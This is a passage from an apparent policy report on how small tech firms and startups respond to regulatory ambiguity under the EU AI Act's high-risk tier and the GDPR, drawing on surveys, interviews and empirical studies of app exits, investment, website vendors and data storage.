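None of these results shows how many small developers were unsure which risk tier their own product fell into. CCIA Europe's figures cover the effects of all EU and national rules, so a founder who cancelled a feature because of privacy law counts the same as one who cancelled a feature to stay out of the high-risk tier. Of the 557 firms in ACT's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), 123 were in the UK, where the AI Act matters only to firms that do business in the EU.

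ACT's result on downgraded features comes closest of these to measuring redesign. But a firm would count as having downgraded a hiring tool whether it removed a score that treats applicants unfairly or a useful search function that the law would have allowed.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about the rules is itself a burden on firms. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports that, according to DutchBasecamp's researchers, much of the cost comes from not knowing what compliance will require. Founders often mentioned AI Act duties that did not yet apply to them. The Amazon-funded research found that businesses unsure of their duties expected to invest nearly 30% less in AI over the following year. It is unclear whether uncertainty caused the difference, since a business with little interest in AI also has little reason to study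 the Act.

DutchBasecamp recruited founders through its own network, partner organisations and an open invitation, and it does not present the results as an estimate for all startups. Founders with a complaint may have been more willing to take part. ACT used commercial survey panels, which should reduce this problem, and reports a margin of error of ±4.4 percentage points for its whole sample. The uncertainty is larger for the developers alone.

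Founders' stated plans may not predict what they do, as the figures on moving abroad suggest. In DutchBasecamp's survey, 24% of founders had moved their headquarters or were considering it, mainly because of regulation. ITPro compares this with an estimate by the Commission's own researchers that 3.3% to 4.3% of venture-backed startups relocate their headquarters. The two figures cover different groups, and companies also move to be near customers or investors. Still, many more founders seem to think about leaving than leave. Surveys can also miss real exits, because founders who have closed their companies are unlikely to receive one.

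The Dutch entrepreneurs most often answered that they planned to do nothing. That could be a mistake for some of them, but most businesses only use AI and have few duties under the Act, so a baker who drafts advertisements with a chatbot, for example, doesn't need a compliance plan.

### Who decides, and when

Interviews reveal more about how a company decides. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews held in September and October 2025 and a workshop that followed. The participants ranged from startups to BMW and included civil society groups. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it and gave access to its network. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) is also based on interviews and covers 23 organisations, but it concentrates on technical standards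 rather than classification.

In the smaller companies, technical staff did much of the legal work. At Tiplu, a medical software company, the head of compliance had spent about a year and a half assessing the Act with a machine learning developer who was interested in regulation. The head of Zana Technologies, a digital health company, said that a startup making high-risk devices has to hire a regulatory officer as well as a technical chief "from day one". A small legal technology company added rounds of legal review to its development work and expected to pay for outside expert opinions.

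Companies also want help from the authorities, but many countries had not yet appointed any. Online checkers are a cheaper source of advice, and Tao and colleagues describe them as a practical option for small firms without legal expertise. However, visit counts do not show how many visitors are developers or what they do with the result.

Some founders look at the question early. Empion, a German company that makes AI for human resources, is the closest real example to the hiring startup. It had already analysed its risks, tested its systems and built in transparency measures. Its head of research described much of this as ordinary good engineering and expected to be ready when the rules applied. Companies in regulated fields may also have a head start, as the co-founder of the Irish robotics company Akara argues in IAPP's *Developers prepare for uncertainty, look to prior regulations*.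 But managers at Tiplu feared that more rules would further delay a medical product already held up by existing ones.

TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August* quotes a commentator who describes a team that becomes a provider by adapting a bought-in model to win a hiring or credit-scoring contract. The commentator thinks most such founders do not realise this until a large customer asks for their quality management documents. No survey has measured how often this happens, but the example is plausible. By the time a customer asks, the team has built the product, so redesigning it costs more than it would have at the start.

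### What customers ask for

Customers' demands can be vaguer than the law. Tiplu sells a tool that helps doctors write medical letters and does not consider it a medical device. Some buyers still wanted a promise that the product met all legal requirements that "may apply", now and in the future. A careful self-assessment doesn't help much with such a clause, because the supplier would have to guarantee that later guidelines and court decisions won't contradict it. Tiplu's head of compliance also received questions from customers' compliance and data protection officers, but thought buyers still had little expertise.

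Small suppliers are at a disadvantage here. Jungheinrich, a large forklift manufacturer, told Hacker and colleagues that big software vendors such as Microsoft offered a solid basis, but that it saw major deficits among smaller ones. A startup might therefore over-comply with the law by preparing a full high-risk file for an exempt product, which could be a sensible way to advertise and win a contract.

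Much of the excessive caution in these accounts comes from customers. The healthcare startup from the 2022 survey said that hospital lawyers would rather do nothing than do something wrong. Carsten Kraus, whom Hacker and colleagues interviewed, had met many clients who did not know what the law allowed. His example was a small business that might want a camera to watch a worker's face and stop a machine in an emergency. Empion noticed similar hesitation but did not think the company was losing sales, because it could now answer customers' questions. Knowing its own classification therefore seems to have helped Empion commercially, whatever the authorities eventually decide.

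### Avoidance, delay and careful wording

Some companies told Hacker and colleagues that they limited or avoided high-risk systems even when this cost them business. These companies may have left a market or redesigned a product, depending on whether they kept the same customers. The study does not count these decisions or describe the abandoned products in enough detail to show how many would have been high-risk.

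Other companies put off preparing until there were authorities to enforce the Act. Hacker and colleagues call this "calculated non-compliance", but the label is too strong for the high-risk duties, which did not yet bind anyone in autumn 2025. Companies that waited to prepare for those duties took a commercial risk, but ignoring the Act's bans, which had applied since February 2025, would have been non-compliance. The study does not separate the two cases.

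An industrial engineering company said it was weighing whether to do more than the law required, wait, or meet enough of the basic requirements to keep any penalty small. The last option would be deliberate partial compliance if a company carried it out after the deadline, much as the economic model would predict. The interviewee thought this option was the wrong approach.

Hacker and colleagues also found that companies described their products in ways that made them seem less exposed to the Act. They stressed distinctions that the Act does not recognise and postponed the technical classification. This is regulatory arbitrage if the product and its customers stay the same. But the law makes the provider's description part of the test, so an honest company also has to choose its words carefully. The hiring startup would be right to write "not for assessing applicants" in its instructions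 if it had removed the requirement marks and stopped selling to recruiters who wanted them.

Clear cases of developers treating a low-risk system as high-risk are harder to find, although the appliedAI Initiative assumed in 2023 that companies in doubt would do this. Hacker and colleagues list avoidance, vague compliance, delay and careful positioning among their themes, but not taking on the high-risk duties unnecessarily. There were too few interviews to show that this response is rare, but its absence from the list suggests that a founder who wants to be safe may prefer avoiding a product to building it with a full compliance file.

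The interviews probably understate deliberate misclassification. Several people gave their own names and their companies' names, and few managers would admit in a published study that they had disguised a product. Some of the strongest claims are about other companies. Empion's head of research, for example, said that competitors ignored the law, but she had an interest in presenting her own company as responsible.

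### Startups under the GDPR

Earlier research on the GDPR describes how startups responded to a law that already applied or was about to. Martin, Matt and colleagues (2019) found in *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation* that some startups abandoned products or redesigned them to use less personal data, while others developed products that helped customers comply. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI companies for *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups* and found that some had created jobs to deal with the law, moved resources to compliance or deleted data.

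Collecting less data is often just compliance, because the GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they use. It becomes over-compliance only when a company gives up data it could lawfully have kept. A founder who says "we deleted data because of the GDPR" may not know which it was, and a researcher can't tell from the answer alone.

Norval, Janssen and colleagues (2021), in *Data Protection and Tech Startups*, interviewed young British technology companies and found gaps between what founders believed the law required and what it actually required. Founders who misunderstand the law can break it without intending to. In a survey, founders who are confidently wrong will not tick "I am not sure", so the share who tick it doesn't measure how many need help.

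The healthcare startup's experience with the GDPR is hard to classify for another reason. It had trained a model to predict how much donated blood hospitals would need, which could have reduced waste, and the early results were promising. It cancelled the project because the hospitals' data protection officers had no way to give it the data it needed. The founder blamed the GDPR. The law may have forbidden the transfer, or the hospitals may have lacked a procedure for a transfer that the law allowed. Only the second would be a case of excessive caution.

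### Small firms and the delay

The associations that represent startups and small technology firms mostly supported postponing the high-risk rules, arguing mainly that companies could not prepare without standards and authorities. In its position paper (EAIF, 2025), the European AI Forum thought it unlikely that the standards would be ready in time. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that only eight member states had clearly appointed market surveillance authorities. Small firms therefore had to guess what compliance meant and risk expensive rework, or hold back their products.

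The associations differed on how much to change. KIBV (2026), the German AI Association's response, said the proposal to link the start of the high-risk duties to certain conditions was a meaningful step. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Position on Digital Omnibus* (2026) went further and asked lawmakers to postpone the transparency duties too. Allied For Startups' *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals* welcomed the changes but warned that simplification would succeed only if it made the rules clear and predictable.

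Founders also campaigned directly. In mid-2025, nearly 30 industry figures, including a co-founder of the AI coding company Lovable, signed a letter published by Sifted, a startup news site. Julia Elf, co-founder of the startup Elfcare, told the site that companies might leave Europe and investors might avoid it. The surveys of intentions partly support her fear, but the low relocation rate and the German funding data are reasons for caution.

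The delay hurt companies that wanted to plan. In *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in January that the proposal alone was slowing compliance spending and creating legal uncertainty. Experts told him that companies could still gain an advantage by preparing early. After the change became law, ACT reminded its members in *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026) that lawmakers had postponed the deadline, not removed it.

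Some small firms want rules that authorities enforce. About 16% of the answers in the 2022 survey were positive about the new duties, and Empion complained that companies which took the law seriously were losing out to those that ignored it. But it did not call for immediate enforcement. Its head of research said that the rules could not work in practice without national authorities in place, and she wanted a guide of about 20 pages instead of long legal documents. Some members of an association may also disagree with its position, since those that have already paid for compliance can be outnumbered by those that have not.

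In Hacker and colleagues' interviews, civil society groups opposed the delay most clearly. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, expected authorities to be lenient at first anyway, and argued that a formal delay would stop them from acting against deliberate and very serious violations. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group, suggested sparing only small and medium-sized firms from strict enforcement for the first two years. Under that plan, a small provider would still have had to classify its system by the original date, but would have faced milder consequences for an honest mistake.

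## What the GDPR did to small firms

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after the EU passed it, so researchers can count apps, investments, website suppliers and stored data before and after that date. Like the AI Act now, the GDPR left firms in doubt. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that the law requires firms to take "appropriate technical and organizational measures" without specifying which ones. A small firm had to decide for itself what was appropriate, much as the hiring startup has to decide whether its requirement marks evaluate applicants.

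### How researchers measure the effect of a law

Most of the studies compare firms or websites that the GDPR affected strongly with similar ones that it affected less, before and after May 2018, because other things changed at the same time. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024), for example, compares the number of trackers on websites, meaning outside services that record what visitors do. On websites exposed to the law, the average rose from 16.6 trackers in the year before it took effect to 22.8 in the 20 months afterwards. On the comparison sites it rose from 9.3 to 19.4. The exposed sites gained about six trackers and the others about ten, so the law may have kept the exposed sites about four trackers below the number they would otherwise have had. Without the comparison sites, the law would appear to have increased tracking.

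This estimate assumes that both groups would have gained the same number of trackers without the law. That is doubtful because the comparison sites started with far fewer and may have been catching up. Good comparison groups for the GDPR are rare. The law covers firms anywhere that target people in the EU, and a firm may apply the law's rules to all its customers because one system is cheaper to run than two.

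Even a perfect comparison would measure only the law's total effect. Firms could have reacted for at least four reasons, each of which would produce a different pattern.

| Reason to react | Example | Where the reaction should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of clear duties | Paying someone to answer requests to delete data | Products with little revenue, and firms with few products |
| Loss of data | Earning less from targeted advertising | Products that depend on personal data |
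| Enforcement | Expecting a fine | Near deadlines, after fines and under strict regulators |
| Ambiguity | Not knowing whether or how a rule applies | Firms at the edge of the law's coverage, until guidance appears |

### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

The largest reported effect on small developers comes from Google Play, the main store for Android apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps from July 2016 to October 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million of them, about 32%, by the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps disappeared in a typical quarter until late 2017, compared with 600,000 in the quarter when the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues estimate that launches of new apps fell by 47.2% afterwards.

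Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare these figures with. They sorted apps by the developer's location and found that 42.1% of apps from EU developers left within a year of the GDPR taking effect. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. They conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, which is possible, since an Indian app can have European users. But the figures would look the same if something else had removed apps worldwide.

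Google's own policies are the obvious candidate for another explanation of the exits. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support a recent version of Android, and in 2018 it began removing outdated ones. Google Play lost more than half a million apps before the end of April 2018, while the number on Apple's store stayed level that spring. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) argues that the study by Janßen and colleagues lacked a control group, left out a key variable and probably overestimated the exits. Janßen and colleagues considered other Google policies and thought they came too early or too late to explain the spike, but did not discuss the removal of outdated apps.

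Some of Janßen and colleagues' evidence fits Google's clean-up just as well as it fits the GDPR. The apps that left had received fewer updates than the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that developers did not want to pay for compliance, but Google was removing apps like these. A better sign that privacy rules mattered is that 29.7% of apps with access to sensitive information left in the first quarter, against 15.6% of other apps. This is not conclusive either, because Google had also threatened to hide or remove apps with such access if they lacked a privacy policy.

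The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because Apple's store had a similar one. However, the fall began on both stores before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute the early start to developers planning ahead, but they also found that developers hardly discussed the GDPR on online forums until early 2018. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to the law rather than other causes, such as a crowded market.

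The apps that left made up about a third of the store but only 3.3% of usage, so most people would not have missed them. The apps that never appeared may have been a greater loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers could not predict which ideas would succeed and gave up good ones along with bad ones. Privacy improved a little in return. The share of new apps requesting sensitive permissions fell from about 50% before the law to about 44% afterwards, though part of this fall continued an earlier trend.

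Janßen and colleagues also surveyed about 650 German app developers in October 2019, of whom 39% were hobbyists and 20% worked for themselves without employees. Of all respondents, 13.7% had temporarily taken down at least one app because of the GDPR, 6.5% had permanently deleted one, and 8.6% had decided not to launch an app they had prepared. These are shares of developers, so they are consistent with the loss of a third of all apps. Developers who had given up entirely were also less likely to answer. Still, permanent deletion seems to have been unusual among those who kept developing apps.

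The same developers named administrative burdens (86%) as a difficulty far more often than additional costs (48%) or lack of knowledge about the details (37%). Lack of knowledge is the closest of these to ambiguity, but a hobbyist may not know a detail that is clear to a lawyer. One respondent reported removing several small apps to minimise risk, "because of the uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". This is the study's clearest example of ambiguity driving a small developer out of a market, but the survey did not count how many others had done the same.

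### Investors

A law can also reduce a startup's funding by making investors more cautious, even if the startup itself changes nothing. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared European technology ventures with ventures in the United States and the rest of the world. After the law took effect, the number of deals and the amount of money raised by European ventures fell relative to the others. The decline was largest for companies that were newer, relied on data, or sold to consumers.

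According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, the first version of the study found 17.6% fewer deals, 39.6% less money per deal, and 19% fewer deals for companies up to three years old. That version came out in November 2018, only six months after the law took effect. Some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave, and data from such a short period can't distinguish postponed deals from lost ones.

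Jia and colleagues found a much smaller decline between 2016, when the EU passed the law, and 2018 than afterwards. Investors could already read the vague wording in 2016, when they had less guidance on it than they did later, so if the wording alone had worried them, they should have reacted sooner. It seems more likely that they reacted to the prospect of enforcement or to the publicity around it. Or they may have noticed the vague wording only when companies tried to comply with it.

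*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors became less likely to lead a group of investors in a European venture or to fund one alone. In completed deals, lead investors also tended to be closer to the company. The lead investor usually does most of the checking before a deal. An American fund may find it hard to judge whether a startup in Lyon complies with an unclear European law, and may prefer to leave that to a French investor. But the fund would do the same if the law were clear and the checking were merely expensive.

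### Websites and their suppliers

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and show videos, and many of these vendors are small technology firms. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) used software to visit 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018. The software appeared to be a visitor in France and recorded which vendors each site contacted. The average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 just before the GDPR took effect to 12.4 a week after, a drop of about 15%. Three quarters of the drop happened within days of the deadline, so most sites had apparently waited until the last minute.

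Small vendors lost the most. Google and Facebook also lost customers, but proportionally fewer than their rivals. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares and runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index for the whole market rose 17%, from 146 to 171.

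The shift to large vendors came more from websites than from their visitors. Concentration rose by a similar amount on sites that used standard consent software and sites that did not. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors may have offered a better product or better compliance. A publisher who cannot tell whether a small vendor follows the law has reason to choose a large vendor with a big legal department, even if its practices are no better.

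By the end of 2018, market concentration and the average number of vendors had returned to their earlier levels, although sites still used 6% fewer advertising vendors. The law may have continued to reduce vendor use, which had been growing by about 6% a year and might otherwise have ended higher. Only about a third of the broken connections between sites and vendors had resumed by then.

*Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared the companies that tracked mobile app users in 2017 and 2020 and, unlike the website study, found very little change in concentration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the concentration index rose from 0.112 to 0.115. When popular apps were given more weight, it fell from 0.071 to 0.067. The two studies do not contradict each other, because a temporary rise in 2018 could have disappeared by 2020, but the app results suggest that the GDPR did not permanently shift the app market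 toward the largest trackers.

Small websites may also have lost visitors. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that less popular sites suffered more than popular ones, most clearly three to nine months after the law took effect, and that the difference remained after 18 months. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) also found small sites vulnerable, but the effect did not change steadily with size. The paper treats the pattern only as an association because small sites differ from large ones in many other ways.

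### Profits and stored data

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies around the world by their exposure to European markets. It found that the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1% but did not reduce their sales, which suggests that their costs rose, not that they lost customers. *The GDPR effect*, Frey and Presidente's summary of a 2022 version, reported larger falls of 8% in profits and 2% in sales across companies of all kinds. The 2022 version estimated exposure from the share of output that each industry in each country sold to the EU, so a firm with no European customers could count as exposed because its industry sold a lot to the EU.

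Ambiguity in the rules could be one cause of the higher costs. Paying to encrypt customer records and paying a lawyer to advise whether they need encrypting both reduce profits, and a company's accounts will not show how much it spent resolving doubt.

Demirer and colleagues used the best comparison group. They drew on records from a large cloud computing provider to compare more than 37,000 firms that operated only in Europe or only in the United States, matched by industry and earlier cloud usage. The two groups followed similar trends before the law. Two years after it took effect, the European firms stored about 26% less data and did about 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. The results were similar for startups alone.

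Demirer and colleagues then estimated that data would have to become 22% more expensive, on average, for a firm to cut back this far. The increase was 28% for software firms and 15% for manufacturers, and it was smaller for larger firms. Because firms spend much more on computing than on storing data, and more still on staff and equipment, the increase raised total production costs by only about 0.6% for software firms and 0.1% for manufacturers.

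These percentages are a poor guide for a small founder because they include only costs that grow with the amount of data. They leave out fixed costs, such as appointing a data protection officer, which weigh most on the smallest firms. They also exclude firms that were not using the cloud provider well before the law took effect, and therefore startups that were launched later or never launched. An average software firm could absorb a 0.6% cost increase, but a hobbyist whose app earns €50 a month could not pay for an hour of legal advice. The modest effect on production costs is therefore consistent with the withdrawal of many small apps.

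Johnson (2024) reviews the economic research and concludes that the GDPR hurt firms' performance, sped up exits and slowed entry. Studies with very different data agree on the direction of these effects, which makes it hard to dispute. Their size is much less certain, and the most dramatic figure, the loss of a third of all apps, rests on the weakest comparison.

### Ambiguity or something else?

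None of these studies measured how unsure firms were about the law. Johnson and colleagues come closest to separating ambiguity from the other causes, because the websites they studied differed in how clearly the law applied to them and in how strict their regulators were.

Websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share. Ambiguity may have made them cautious, since a site outside Europe with few European readers could not easily tell whether it "targeted" them and so fell under the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues have another explanation. Fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue, so a site with 5% of its readers in Europe risks as much as an equally large site with 95%, while earning far less from its European readers. Its owner would have reason to cut more vendors even if he were certain that the law applied.

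In November 2018, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published guidance on what "targeting" meant. If doubt about the word's meaning had caused the cuts, foreign sites that the guidance excluded from the GDPR should have added vendors again. But the study's last visit was on 3 December, too soon to see whether they did.

Johnson and colleagues measured strictness with a 2008 survey in which 4,835 organisations that handled personal data rated their national regulators. After accounting for other differences between sites, they found that a strict regulator alone made no statistically clear difference to how many vendors a site used. Sites did use fewer vendors when people in their main countries were searching for information about the GDPR, but this link was weaker where regulators were strict. One explanation is that sites expected lax regulators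 to act only when the public was paying attention, which would be a reaction to enforcement. However, Johnson and colleagues warn that the survey ratings and the search data are both poor substitutes for what website owners actually expected.

Two later events are more informative. In autumn 2020, the advertising industry introduced a revised standard for recording visitors' consent, and in spring 2021 the French regulator began to enforce its rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. Both times, websites cut vendors and the market became more concentrated. Each event made the rules clearer and penalties more likely at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate fully. But if websites had limited their vendors mainly because the rules were vague, clearer rules should have led them to use more vendors rather than fewer.

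Weak enforcement could also explain why websites returned to their old habits in 2018. In a survey by the European Data Protection Board, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked staff, money or technical resources. Regulators repeatedly criticised the industry's practices but did not fine anyone over them until December 2020, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Small firms in other industries did receive fines, but usually not ruinous ones. Of the 1,730 publicly known GDPR fines that Demirer and colleagues collected, a quarter were below €2,000. A founder who knew only the maximum fine, €20 million or 4% of revenue, whichever is higher, would have overestimated the danger.

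The cloud study cannot isolate the effect of ambiguity either. Demirer and colleagues infer the 22% increase from firms' behaviour, so it includes anything that made firms store less data than prices would predict, whether a clear legal duty or a founder's excess caution.

Like the British founders mentioned earlier, some small firms may also have misread the law without being in any doubt about it. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, describes several misconceptions among small and medium-sized firms.

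To isolate the effect of ambiguity, researchers would need to compare firms with the same duties and the same chance of a fine but different amounts of guidance. If one country's regulator published a detailed guide for small online shops a year before its neighbour did, a researcher could compare how many shops in each country closed, deleted data or removed features during that year. Shop owners might take the guide as a sign that inspections were coming, though, which would weaken the test.

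Until someone runs such a test, the evidence favours the other explanations. Compliance costs were most damaging for apps with few users and firms with less revenue to cover fixed costs. The loss of data explains why investors avoided data-related ventures and why apps with sensitive permissions left sooner. Enforcement is consistent with both the last-minute cuts of May 2018 and the later cuts. Ambiguity probably added to all three problems, since a vague duty costs more to obey than a clear one, but no study shows by how much.

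### Newspapers, doorbells and excess caution

When the GDPR took effect, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked readers in the EU. The law did not require them to do this. It covers a business outside the EU only if the business offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. A Chicago newspaper does not come under the law just because a tourist from Chicago reads it in Paris.

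The newspapers did have reason to worry. Johnson and colleagues found that the *Tribune*'s site had contacted 55 vendors and the *Times*'s site 63, and tracking European readers across the internet to show them ads could well count as monitoring. The publishers could have switched off the trackers for European visitors or asked for consent. But those readers probably brought in little advertising money, and blocking them was simple. The publishers left the European market, which would have made commercial sense even if the law had been clear.

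Few large sites blocked European visitors. Johnson and colleagues found only 42 that did among the 27,303 in their sample. A separate list contained 1,361 blocking sites, but only 13 were in the sample, so blocking may have been more common among smaller sites, which the sample would miss. A week after the law took effect, half of the 42 had not reduced their vendors at all, though some may have started blocking later. A site that turns away European visitors but still loads its trackers loses those visitors without solving its legal problem.

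A better example of over-compliance comes from Vienna. In October 2018, the city's public housing company said it would replace tenants' names with flat numbers on the doorbells of about 220,000 flats, after a tenant complained that the names violated the GDPR. The law covers automated processing of personal data and manual records in an organised filing system, and a name beside a doorbell is hardly either. The European Commission said the GDPR did not require the change. The landlord could perhaps have argued that it took the names from computerised tenancy records, but even then the law allows uses of personal data that serve a legitimate interest, and helping visitors find the right door seems to be one. In any case, the landlord could have removed only the names of tenants who objected.

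The housing company was a large public body with access to lawyers, so a lack of expertise does not explain its decision very well. A better explanation may be that new labels are cheap and most of the inconvenience falls on tenants, visitors and delivery drivers. An organisation can easily be too careful when the burden falls on other people. A small AI developer who prepares a full high-risk file for an exempt tool bears the whole expense, which may be why the interviews contained so few examples of this. Removing a useful feature is a cheaper form of caution, and customers bear much of the loss.

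### From the GDPR to the high-risk tier

Few firms could avoid the GDPR, because even a list of employees contains personal data. Most therefore had to work out how to comply, and only firms such as the American newspapers had to ask whether the law applied to them. The AI Act's high-risk tier covers some systems but not others that look much the same, so the hiring startup's main question is whether its system is covered. The GDPR has its own "high risk" threshold, which determines when a firm must carry out an impact assessment, but none of these studies examined that threshold.

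Because of this difference, small firms will probably respond differently to the AI Act. An app developer who stayed in Europe could reduce the GDPR's burden by collecting less data but could seldom escape it, whereas the hiring startup can leave the high-risk tier entirely by removing its requirement marks and still sell to the same recruiters. If many developers do this, the AI Act could lead to fewer visible exits than the GDPR did and more products that do slightly less than they could.

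Developers are also unlikely to withdraw many products at once in December 2027. The GDPR applied to old and new apps on the same day, while the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Developers with existing products will therefore have more reason to postpone a major update than to withdraw the product. Researchers who count only withdrawn products would miss these delays.

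Fixed costs and cautious customers' preference for large vendors will probably hurt small firms under the AI Act too. Both laws also give foreign startups with few European customers a similar incentive to leave the EU. The AI Act's percentage fines are based on worldwide turnover, so a startup in Toronto that earns 2% of its revenue in the EU risks a fine based on all of its revenue. The Act's lower cap for small firms limits that risk, but leaving the EU would cost the startup only 2% of its revenue, so it might leave over a doubt that a French competitor would pay a lawyer to resolve.

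Investors hardly reacted to the GDPR until it took effect, so a funding gap between risk tiers may still appear among German AI startups, where there is none now. Website operators made most of their changes in the last few days before the GDPR took effect and reversed many of them when no fines followed. If the authorities that enforce the AI Act are as short of staff as the data protection authorities were, developers' behavior in the first months after December 2027 may not show how they will behave in the long run.

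Researchers will have an advantage they lacked with the GDPR, because the high-risk tier covers only some uses. They can compare hiring tools with marketing tools that similar firms sell in the same countries. They could also compare hiring tools that closely match an example in the Commission's final guidelines with those that fall between examples. Both groups would answer to the same authorities and, if they turned out to be high-risk, face the same duties. If developers withdrew or cut back the unclear tools more often than the clearly high-risk ones, ambiguity would be the most likely reason.

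## What firms do under other laws that let them judge their own coverage

Under the GDPR, a firm decides for itself whether its use of personal data is risky enough to require an impact assessment. Firms make similar judgments under the laws on medical software, hiring tools in New York City and "high-impact" AI in South Korea. All four already apply, so firms have had to make these decisions even when they were unsure.

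| Law | Unclear phrase | Who decides first | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | "likely to result in a high risk" | The organisation using the data | The data protection authority |
| Medical Device Regulation, Rule 11 | "information which is used to take decisions" | The software's maker | National authorities, plus an outside certifier for the higher classes |
| New York City Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | The employer | A city agency |
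| South Korea's AI Basic Act | "significant impact" | The firm supplying the AI | The science ministry |

### Impact assessments under the GDPR

Article 35 binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For the hiring tool, the controller is normally the recruitment agency, and the startup only has to help it. The controller describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to people and how it will reduce them. If the risk stays high despite these measures, the controller must consult its data protection authority before the processing starts.

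Three kinds of processing always need an assessment: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. For other cases, firms rely on guidelines with nine criteria, which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017. The table shows how the criteria apply to an agency that uses the hiring tool.

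| Criterion | Does the agency meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | Arguably, because the marks compare applicants with requirements |
| Automated decisions with serious effects | No, if recruiters really decide |
| Systematic monitoring | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Only if applications include details such as a disability |
| Large scale | Depends on the number of applicants |
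| Combining datasets | Not unless the tool adds data from elsewhere |
| Vulnerable people | Probably, since employees count and applicants have no more power than they do |
| New technology | Probably, if the tool uses a language model |
| Keeping people from a right, service or contract | Arguably, if recruiters reject applicants on the basis of the marks |

A controller that meets two criteria should normally carry out an assessment, and sometimes one criterion is enough. The agency probably meets two. It may still conclude that the risk is low, but the authorities expect it to write down its reasons. When it is unclear whether the law requires an assessment, the authorities recommend doing one anyway.

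This advice is easy to follow because an impact assessment is mainly a document, and a small firm can write a short one itself. Advice to treat a system as high-risk when in doubt would be much harder to follow under the AI Act, where that classification brings ten duties and possibly a six-figure bill.

Each national authority must also publish a list of processing that needs an assessment. In 2018 the European Data Protection Board reviewed 22 draft lists and asked for changes to make them more consistent. The French authority's list includes profiling people for human resources purposes. A separate French list exempts routine staff administration in organisations with fewer than 250 employees, unless it involves profiling. A twelve-person agency in Lyon can therefore see that its holiday records need no assessment, but it still has to decide whether the hiring tool's marks amount to profiling.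 In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the national lists with EU-wide ones. This would help a startup with customers in several countries, but the agency would still have to make that decision itself.

Reliable figures on how often small firms carry out data protection impact assessments are hard to find, because firms do not have to publish them, and an authority sees one only if it asks for it or if the firm consults it about a risk that remains high. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish a firm that correctly decided it needs no assessment from one that has never heard of Article 35. Small firms' misconceptions about the GDPR suggest that both kinds of firm exist, but do not show how common each is.

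Authorities do sometimes penalise firms for failing to carry out an assessment. In 2020 the Finnish authority fined Kymen Vesi, a regional water company, €16,000 for tracking employees through their vehicles without an assessment. The case was fairly clear under the guidelines, since it combined systematic monitoring with vulnerable people. Firms would learn more about how to treat ambiguity from fines in doubtful cases, but an authority with few staff has little reason to start with those.

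Customers can have more influence than the authority over whether a startup writes an assessment. A hospital or a large employer with its own data protection officer will often want an assessment before it buys and needs the supplier's help to write it, so a startup may end up drafting assessments that the law requires of its customers. A small agency without such an officer is less likely to ask for one.

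### Medical software and the wellness label

Until 2021, EU law put most stand-alone medical software in class I, the lowest-risk class, in which makers certify their own products. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation now puts software in class IIa if its maker intends it to provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa or above, and all other medical software stays in class I.

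Devices in class IIa or higher need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to inspect them. Because the maker classifies its own device, one that wrongly chooses class I can sell the product without anyone outside the firm examining it first, although national authorities can still step in later.

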